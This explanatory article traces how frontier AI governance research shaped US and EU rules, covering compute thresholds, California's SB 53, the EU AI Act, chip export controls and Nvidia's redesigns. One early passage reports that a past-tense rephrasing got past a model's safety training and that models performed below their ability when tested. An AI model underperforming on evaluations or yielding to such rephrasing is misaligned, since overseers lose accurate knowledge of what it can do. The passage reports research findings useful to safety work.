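# Governance Research on Frontier AI and Its Use by US and EU Policymakers

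## Frontier AI, governance research and the bodies that make the rules

Research on the governance of frontier AI examines what governments and companies should require of developers of the most capable AI models. The field is about ten years old and still small. Researchers work at universities, nonprofit institutes, think tanks, testing organisations and the AI companies themselves. Officials in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have taken definitions, numerical thresholds and lists of duties from this research. How far it changed the rules is harder to establish, because legislators seldom explain in public what persuaded them, and researchers and their funders have reasons to believe that their work was influential.

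### Frontier models and how developers train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Earlier AI systems did a single job, but a general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question. Stanford researchers coined the wider term "foundation model" in 2021 for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Most foundation models are much less capable than frontier models.

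Because the frontier moves every few months, legislators have mostly defined it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's 2025 law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, gives the full text. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which must show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a GPAI model is presumed to belong to an upper tier, GPAI models with systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run of that size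 costs tens of millions of euros. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to fall in the EU's upper tier but would not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

"Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could cause large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Some writers instead use the phrase for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses.

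*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training, the process that turns a very large body of data into a working model. A developer first collects and cleans text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, a network makes predictions about that material, and an algorithm reduces the errors by adjusting the network's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples and rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, as with mathematics and code. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so even its developer has to test it to find out what it can do. The finished weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

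### Why governments treat developers as a regulatory problem

Frontier AI is hard to govern partly because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it gave a particular answer, and tests before release miss problems. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got past a model's safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense, and others in which models performed below their ability when tested.

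Developers also know things that officials do not, including what data they used, which safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests. They often have stronger systems in-house than any they sell. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Much of the harm from a misused model would fall on third parties rather than the developer, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Legislatures move more slowly than developers, and a major law can take years to draft and negotiate.

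The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to review, makes no policy recommendations. A reader can accept all its findings and still think that a rule written now would lock in the wrong safeguards, a risk that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while society stays exposed.

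California's legislature justified SB 53 in the law's findings by stating that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

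### Who does the research

Governments often lack the staff to work through these problems themselves, which leaves room for outsiders.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university centre, combines technical research on AI with policy analysis. Its publications range from July 2023 work on international institutions for advanced AI to November 2026 work on methods for inspecting the inside of a model.

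GovAI, formerly the Centre for the Governance of AI, began in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games, on the premise that AI would probably transform the world within decades. Its researchers left Oxford University in 2021 to form an independent institute. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its mission as helping decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI by doing research and training people for jobs in the field.

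Think tanks study AI alongside many other subjects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington was founded in 1962 to study foreign and security policy, and now also compares state AI bills. Evaluators test AI models. METR, a California nonprofit, grew out of an effort to measure whether AI systems could act on their own in ways that might cause catastrophe. Governments also have evaluators, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department.

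Company policy teams exist to put their employer's case to governments, though their members also publish research. Anthropic, founded in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safe, has such a team.

These groups overlap. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-wrote a paper on AI agents that GovAI published in January 2025, and by November he was working on international policy at Anthropic. GovAI also advises AI companies on how to write their safety frameworks, and one of its staff helped to draft the EU document on what such frameworks should contain. These ties may well make the advice better informed, but they also mean that an organisation described as "independent" may be legally separate from the industry and still be close to it.

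### The questions the field asks

Seven questions recur, roughly in the order in which a legislator would meet them.

1. *Which models should a law cover?* Training compute is the usual measure, but some bills use money. Michigan's House Bill 4668, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model.
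2. *What should developers test?* The main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
3. *What should they disclose, and to whom?* Publication lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it can also expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 lets developers redact on both grounds if they describe and justify the redaction.
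4. *Who controls the chips?* Frontier training needs a great many specialised processors, which are easier to count and to withhold than software. Proposals include export controls and a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers.
5. *May developers publish the weights?* An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, helps researchers and smaller firms. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily.
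6. *How much evidence should lawmakers require before they act?* This is the evidence dilemma in practical form.
7. *How should anyone oversee AI that does AI research?* Such systems work inside the company, beyond the reach of rules that begin at public release. SB 53 makes large developers assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries, by default every three months.

### Where research enters US policy

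A president can direct federal agencies by executive order without waiting for Congress. Researchers who reach White House staff at the right moment can therefore influence policy quickly, but a president can reverse that policy just as quickly. In 2021 President Biden issued a memorandum committing agencies to evidence-based decisions. President Trump withdrew it four years later and issued his own order on scientific standards.

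An agency generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments and consider them before making a binding rule. It can also issue a request for information, which need not lead to a rule. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* lists replies to two such requests, on national AI priorities and on AI accountability.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI consultations, removed short and duplicate ones, and analysed the remaining 2,664. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This gap counts against the idea that companies use comments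 to bury agencies in technical material. Tran and colleagues had no way to measure the comments' effect on regulators, so the study does not show that the better-referenced ones prevailed. They also note that companies can use lobbying, testimony and the press.

Congressional committees invite witnesses to hearings and publish their written testimony, so a paper can enter the record when a witness cites it. Private briefings leave much less of a public record. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) mentions briefing congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on AI rules, but only the participants know what resulted.

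So far, the binding US rules written specifically for frontier developers have come from the states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York its RAISE Act that December; a New York amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two laws closely into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and active federal opposition to state regulation. Because legislators borrow from one another, research that shapes one state's bill can influence bills in other states whose sponsors never read it. State legislatures also leave useful records of why provisions were written. In one analysis of a frontier AI bill, California State Assembly committee staff explained that a new $100 million revenue threshold was meant to spare small startups.

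### Where research enters EU policy

An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three then settle the text in a trilogue. Researchers can answer the Commission's consultations, suggest amendments to members of Parliament and brief national ministries. Trilogues are held in private, so at that stage outsiders have to rely on leaks and personal contacts.

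For GPAI models, much of the practical detail came after the AI Act had passed. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) distinguishes between the two main documents of July 2025. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of whom the duties cover, and the Code of Practice lists measures providers can take to meet them. The code is voluntary but has legal weight. Under the provision reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code to show compliance until a European standard exists, and those that don't must prove to the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Researchers who contribute to the code can therefore affect what companies do even if they had no influence on the Act itself.

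The Act is not final either. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows the law as of 27 July 2026, including amendments made by a law called the Digital Omnibus.

### How to trace influence

Borrowed wording is the best evidence that a paper influenced a law. If an unusual phrase, number or list appears in a paper and later in a law, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. SB 53 describes a foundation model as trained on a broad data set and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, which closely follows the Stanford researchers' definition. But the drafters may have copied that wording from an earlier law without reading the paper.

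The Commission cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, in its estimate of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. The document containing the estimate dates from after the AI Act's adoption, so it shows that officials used Epoch AI's figure to explain the threshold, but not how they chose the threshold. Citations can also be a formality. Tran and colleagues report a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

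Commissioning a study shows that officials wanted advice, but they may still ignore it. In California, SB 53 largely adopts the recommendations of the expert group behind the state's report on frontier AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The statute also names the group in its findings and cites its work, which is stronger evidence that officials used the research than a commission alone.

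Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice, and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on it. These roles show that both men had access to the drafting process, but not which sentences either man changed or whether someone else in the post would have written the same ones.

These four kinds of evidence (a policy text, citation, commission or appointment) establish documented use because an outsider can check them. Claimed influence rests only on the word of the researchers or their funders. The same annual report can contain both. GovAI states that a paper on regulating frontier AI, which several of its researchers helped to write, appeared in testimony to the House and Senate, and it links to the testimony. It also states that its report on open-sourcing models "is referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", but provides no supporting document.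 The second claim may be true, but readers cannot check it because the trilogue was closed.

Dates alone are weak evidence that research influenced a policy. Suppose an institute publishes a report in March urging that developers disclose serious accidents within ten days, and in June a senator introduces a bill with a ten-day deadline. The senator's staff may have taken the deadline from the report. They may equally have taken it from an older law on data breaches, or the institute may have heard in January what the bill would contain and written its report in support. The dates would be the same in all three cases. A draft of the bill from before March that already contained the deadline would count heavily against the institute's claim to have originated it, while a committee analysis crediting the report would support that claim considerably.

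## From 2016: the first research agendas and the case for controlling chips

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, researchers based mostly at Oxford and Cambridge published two long documents on what could go wrong with AI. Both consist largely of open questions, and neither proposes a law. Some of those questions, including who controls the chips, reached legislators years later.

### What researchers worried about in 2018

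Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed GovAI, wrote the broader of the two, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). It compared the field to planning a new city. Some researchers would study the technical landscape, as an engineer studies the price and strength of steel. Others would study politics, which in a city means the rival motives of developers, residents and businesses. A last group would draw the master plan, which Dafoe called "ideal governance". He wrote for readers who prioritize extreme risks, and he named four: surveillance and autonomous weapons that make dictatorship permanent, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals differ from human ones, and competition so fierce that everyone gives up what they value to keep pace.

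The field was tiny, and GovAI described it in its 2018 annual report as "in its infancy." GovAI's funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that also paid for much of the later work on chips.

Several of Dafoe's questions have since become practical. He asked whether anyone could measure the inputs to AI progress, such as compute, talent and data, and legislators now use training compute to decide which models a law covers. He imagined a laboratory that expects superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, possibly including AI research. SB 53's rules on internal use address a similar situation. He also asked how a state might close off AI research or "assets (like compute)", which is the closest he came to anticipating the export controls of 2022.

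Dafoe also considered a world authority, modelled on 1940s plans for atomic energy, that would itself hold the dangerous technology, and early commitments to share future AI wealth. Neither the US nor the EU has legislated for either idea. He conceded that ideal governance was the least developed part of his agenda.

The other document, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered only deliberate harm involving technology that existed or was plausible within five years, including automated hacking and phishing, drone attacks, and AI-assisted propaganda and surveillance. Its questions were narrower than Dafoe's and closer to existing law, which may be why more of them have counterparts in legislation. Brundage and colleagues asked about protecting whistleblowers, which SB 53 now does, and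 about making machines identify themselves to the people they talk to, which the EU AI Act requires of chatbots. They also suggested "central access", in which customers use a model on the provider's servers without receiving the underlying code. Companies widely adopted this without any law requiring it. Their proposal that researchers assess a paper's risks before publishing it has not become a general legal duty in the US or the EU.

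These matches are weak evidence of influence. Whistleblower protection is standard in business regulation, and Brundage and colleagues referred to the machine-identification rule by a nickname, a "Blade Runner law", and did not present it as their own invention. The careers of the 26 authors are a firmer link to later policy. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Helen Toner joined the think tank that did most of the early US research on chips.

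On hardware, Brundage and colleagues asked whether governments could monitor the world's computing resources as they monitor fissile material, and whether this monitoring should include video game consoles. They wondered about chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model without deleting the original. They also warned that secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones and that, to their knowledge, nobody had developed any specifically for AI.

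### The argument for governing through hardware

The full argument for controlling chips came in 2024, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. They credited Tim Hwang with one of the first treatments of the subject, in 2018. The 19 authors disagreed about which of the policies they described were desirable. Three of them had also worked on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and five worked at OpenAI, which uses very large numbers of chips.

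The case for controlling chips starts from the premise that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months, or grown about sixteenfold every two years, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together, so reaching the frontier required a great deal of hardware.

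Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a large power connection. Researchers estimated that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

Computing power is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas no one can keep others from using a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

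Computing power is *quantifiable* because officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and capacity to exchange data. They have no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes these machines. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect almost every frontier developer.

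Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other things that go into a model, and against the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

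Sastry and colleagues based the ratings on judgment, not measurement, but the low scores for a trained model matter to their argument. People can run a copy of a model on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it, and thieves can steal the weights. Sastry and colleagues concluded that rules on how people use AI would miss the worst cases unless governments could also see and influence training.

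They described a range of policies this would allow. The mildest are an international registry of chips and reports by cloud companies on very large training runs. More drastic ones include chips that cannot link into large clusters, chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, and a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties must turn together. They called enforcement through the chips themselves "highly speculative".

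### The authors' own limits

The most serious limit on chip controls is algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today and that the requirement halves annually. In five years it would take about 3 × 10^23, which is within reach of many more organisations. Chip controls would still affect whoever was training the largest model, since the frontier would have moved up, but they would do little about the older ability. They are therefore more useful if the danger lies in being at the frontier than if it lies in reaching some fixed level. In the second case they only delay the danger, though Sastry and colleagues suggested that society could use the delay to build defences with the better models it already had.

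Controls on chips also leave a gap for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task with far less compute than a general-purpose model uses. Developers might also learn to split training across many modest data centres, which would be harder to spot. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what is running inside it.

Giving governments these powers also creates risks. Reports on computing can expose private activity and trade secrets. Hackers could hijack a remote off-switch, and a state could abuse the power to decide who may use large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues recommended exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology.

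A think tank in Brussels soon took up the argument. In *Advanced AI*, a 2024 report for the International Center for Future Generations, Juijn named the paper by Sastry and colleagues as one of two especially valuable sources. He proposed that the EU and the US tell each other where their largest clusters are and who is planning training runs above 10^26 operations. The AI Act classifies models by compute, but it does not require chip owners to register their chips. Juijn's report does not show that EU lawmakers took up the idea.

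### CSET and the export controls of October 2022

The main US controls on AI chips came sixteen months before the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so any research that influenced them must be older still. Much of the relevant work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2020 its researchers Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why state-of-the-art chips were essential for cost-effective AI. CSET then mapped the semiconductor supply chain country by country, and in January 2021 Khan argued that the US and its allies should use their control of its core segments to keep their advantage and deter misuse.

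By then, CSET's staff were moving into government. Jason Matheny, its founding director, took a senior White House technology post in March 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Khan joined the council's staff too. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence.

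People who had studied this supply chain, and in Khan's case had argued for exploiting it, held relevant posts while officials prepared the rule. The publications and appointments that document this do not show who drafted the rule or whether it would have been different without CSET. Matheny had left for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, three months before the rule came out. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, had also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, so the White House had heard similar advice from an official body.

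### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The 2022 rule applied to chips that crossed two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform per second by the number of bits in each number it handled. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Both limits made technical sense because frontier training spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

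Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its data link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. Because the A800 crossed only one of the limits, Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The company later did the same with the newer H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, had the same processing power but a slower link. At the speed Juijn gives for the H100, 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, both chips score 15,832, more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower link.

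In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, but its memory, which the revised score did not count, was faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users.

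Nvidia complied with the rule each time. Officials wanted to limit China's AI capability, but they couldn't measure that directly from chip specifications, so they regulated the specifications as a proxy. A capable engineering firm could change those specifications while preserving much of what its customers wanted. LawAI still describes compute as "uniquely detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" in its report for 2025, but it lists how to design compute measures that resist circumvention as an open research question.

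Policy then became less predictable. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed course that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of the H200, a chip with the same processing score as the H100.

### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and smuggling

Chipmakers object that the controls cost them revenue and let competitors take the market. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion after the April 2025 decision on the H20. The usual reply is that AI chips have been scarce, so chipmakers will find other buyers for the chips they cannot sell to China. Sastry and colleagues reported that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. This argument is stronger for Nvidia's standard products than for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China.

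A related objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips. Critics point to the fairly advanced processor that appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023. The analyst Paul Scharre worried that the US had acted too early and might have done better to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. Gregory Allen, another analyst, replied that China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before October 2022. Even if the controls did not start this effort, they may have sped it up by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers at home. The strength of this objection depends partly on how well Chinese factories can manage without ASML's best machines. Some engineers think the factories can make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

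Smuggling directly tests excludability, or whether some users can be kept from getting chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Supporters of the controls answer that illegal supply is smaller, more expensive and less reliable than an open market. They have also looked for ways to track where chips go and who uses them.

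### Customer checks and chip location

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Several researchers, including Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, proposed closing this gap by having cloud companies check who was renting large amounts of compute, using checks modelled on those in banking. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the government to require US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a sufficiently large model.

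GovAI, where Heim had been a researcher, wrote in its report for 2023 and early 2024 that the US government was "now" exploring such measures. The report links to a Federal Register notice from January 2021, which contains an order from President Trump's first term directing the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers as a defence against hackers. Customer checks were already US policy, then, before GovAI's paper appeared. The researchers may have contributed the narrower idea of applying the checks to large AI training runs. The published proposals predate the Biden order, but that order does not credit them. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. A year later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet.

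Location verification is meant to catch smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since distance or a congested network may have caused the delay. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in another device, so it depends on the kind of secure hardware that Brundage and colleagues asked about in 2018.

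The US government has shown interest in controls built into chips since at least October 2023. That month, the Commerce Department revised its export rule and asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. GovAI sent the department comments on its chip controls, though nothing public shows what effect they had. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of export and require sellers to report diverted chips. Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking and off-switches as a security risk, but in December 2025 it said it had built optional software that could show a chip's location.

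Congress has also tried to set export rules through the annual defence bill. The Senate's version for fiscal year 2026 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. Its sponsors wanted American buyers to get scarce chips first, whereas most of the researchers' proposals were meant to help governments find out who was training powerful models.

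## 2021 to 2023: defining foundation models and bringing them under the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that focused on what people use AI for and would sort AI systems into four classes of risk. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe these as banned uses, high-risk uses with heavy duties, limited-risk uses with some transparency duties, and everything else. Language models such as GPT-3 already existed, but they did not fit neatly into any of the four classes.

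### A law built on intended purpose

A system's risk class depended on its intended purpose, which Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks, check the training data and document the design before selling it, while the provider of a spam filter has almost no duties.

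A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this kind. Suppose an American company sells access to a model that completes text, and a ten-person firm in Lyon uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. Under the Commission's draft, the Lyon firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to answer for training data it had never seen. The American company, which chose the data, might have no duties. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The problem also extended beyond a few famous models. Mozilla (2022) pointed out that cloud companies already sold many pre-trained models, such as ones that recognise objects in pictures, often without stating a purpose.

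The Council first proposed an explicit exemption for general-purpose AI systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, these systems had no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

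### Stanford's definition and what lawmakers did with it

Three months earlier, more than 100 researchers at Stanford had named these models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). The paper defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of "downstream tasks". One way to adapt a model is to fine-tune it, or train it a little further on examples of a particular job. In self-supervision, the training exercises come from the data itself. For example, software hides a word in a sentence and the model predicts it. Nobody needs to label the sentences by hand, so developers can use far more of them.

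Bommasani and colleagues thought two features set these models apart. One was *emergence*, meaning that abilities arise from training without anyone designing them. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a written prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained it for nor expected. The other was *homogenization*, meaning that many products come to depend on the same few models and inherit their flaws. The Lyon firm would have this problem if the model it rented were biased against some applicants.

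The Stanford researchers rejected the term "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that the models were unfinished and needed adapting. EU legislators eventually chose it anyway. The table compares Stanford's definition with three later legal ones.

| Element | Stanford (2021) | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | EU AI Act (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Foundation model | Dual-use foundation model | General-purpose AI model | Foundation model |
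| Training data | Broad data | Broad data | A large amount of data, as an example only | A broad data set |
| Self-supervision | Generally | Generally | As an example only | Dropped |
| Range of use | Adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| Generality | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Displays significant generality | Designed for generality of output |
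| Size | No minimum | At least tens of billions of parameters | No minimum | No minimum |
| Danger | Not mentioned | Performs well, or easily could, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exclusions | None | None; safeguards do not exempt a model | Models used for research, development or prototyping before release | None |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept the start of Stanford's definition almost word for word, then narrowed it according to how easily someone could modify a model for dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Stanford's researchers had been interested in how people adapt a model to useful work. In Aspen Digital's collection of annotated legal definitions, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues record that civil-rights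 and labour groups objected because the order's most concrete category of model left out surveillance, discrimination and harm to workers. The order used the category mainly to decide which developers had to report to the government.

The AI Act's definition differs most from Stanford's. It mentions data and self-supervision only after the words "including where", so a model trained in some other way can still qualify. It also depends on what a model can already do, rather than on whether it can be adapted. A model that does nothing well until someone fine-tunes it fits Stanford's definition, but it may not be "capable of competently performing" many tasks. Stan Adams, who wrote the entry on the EU's guidelines in the same collection, notes that the Commission has not explained what "competently" means.

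Miranda Bogen's entry on SB 53 traces California's definition of a foundation model to the Stanford paper and suggests that the EU's deliberations probably influenced the phrase about generality. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 supports this suggestion. It defined a foundation model as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. SB 53 also uses "generality of output" and "distinctive tasks", which do not appear in Stanford's definition. The Stanford wording therefore seems to have reached California's law through the Parliament's draft, though the EU later dropped the draft's terminology.

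### The campaign to cover general-purpose systems

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce risks that could destroy humanity, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. It dates its first *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) to that August. After the Slovenian text appeared, FLI campaigned for the opposite rule. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed a legal definition of general-purpose systems and a list of duties for the companies that build them. These companies would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks after release, register their systems, and let an outside body check them before sale. The proposal cited the Stanford paper and reused its phrase about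 broad data and downstream tasks, which is evidence that the academic work reached a lobbying text within a year.

FLI's case relied less on catastrophic risk than might be expected. It borrowed an argument from the responsible AI organisation ALLAI that small firms would bear the whole burden of compliance if the Act left out the original developers of the systems they used. This argument suited EU policymakers, since the developers were nearly all American or Chinese and many of the small firms were European.

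FLI wrote that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its proposal in a draft committee opinion. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report. Politico also reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of FLI's arguments. Zenner's view is better evidence than FLI's own because he was among the people it was trying to persuade, but he did not credit FLI with any particular amendment.

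In late 2022, just after ChatGPT launched, the Council agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. But it left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Byte by byte*, 2023).

A different group of researchers pressed Parliament to go further. In April 2023 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and several others published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), with more than 50 signatories. The AI Now Institute summarised its five points:

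1. The category should be broad and should not stop at chatbots.
2. The models had already caused harm, which companies further down the supply chain could not fully fix.
3. The law should therefore cover development as well as use.
4. Developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.
5. Legislators should avoid narrow tests that would turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise.

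Myers West told NBC Washington that ChatGPT had drawn attention to the exemption but that the problem predated ChatGPT (*Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*).

AI Now and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the law to cover the same companies, but for different reasons. The AI Now group stressed harms that had already happened. In its position for the trilogue, FLI (2023) asked legislators to cover systems that could act by themselves, for instance by creating dangerous chemicals, or plan over long periods. Legislators could agree with either group and support the same clause, so it is hard to credit either one with the result. On 17 April 2023, twelve MEPs published an open letter calling for rules on powerful general-purpose AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that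 the letter followed an appeal by AI experts to widen the Act, but the order of events is weak evidence that the appeal prompted the letter.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Under it, every provider of a foundation model would have the same duties, whatever the model's size. These included writing documentation for the companies that build on the model, running a quality management system and entering the model in an EU database, none of which Slovenia's text had required.

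### Stanford's test of Parliament's draft

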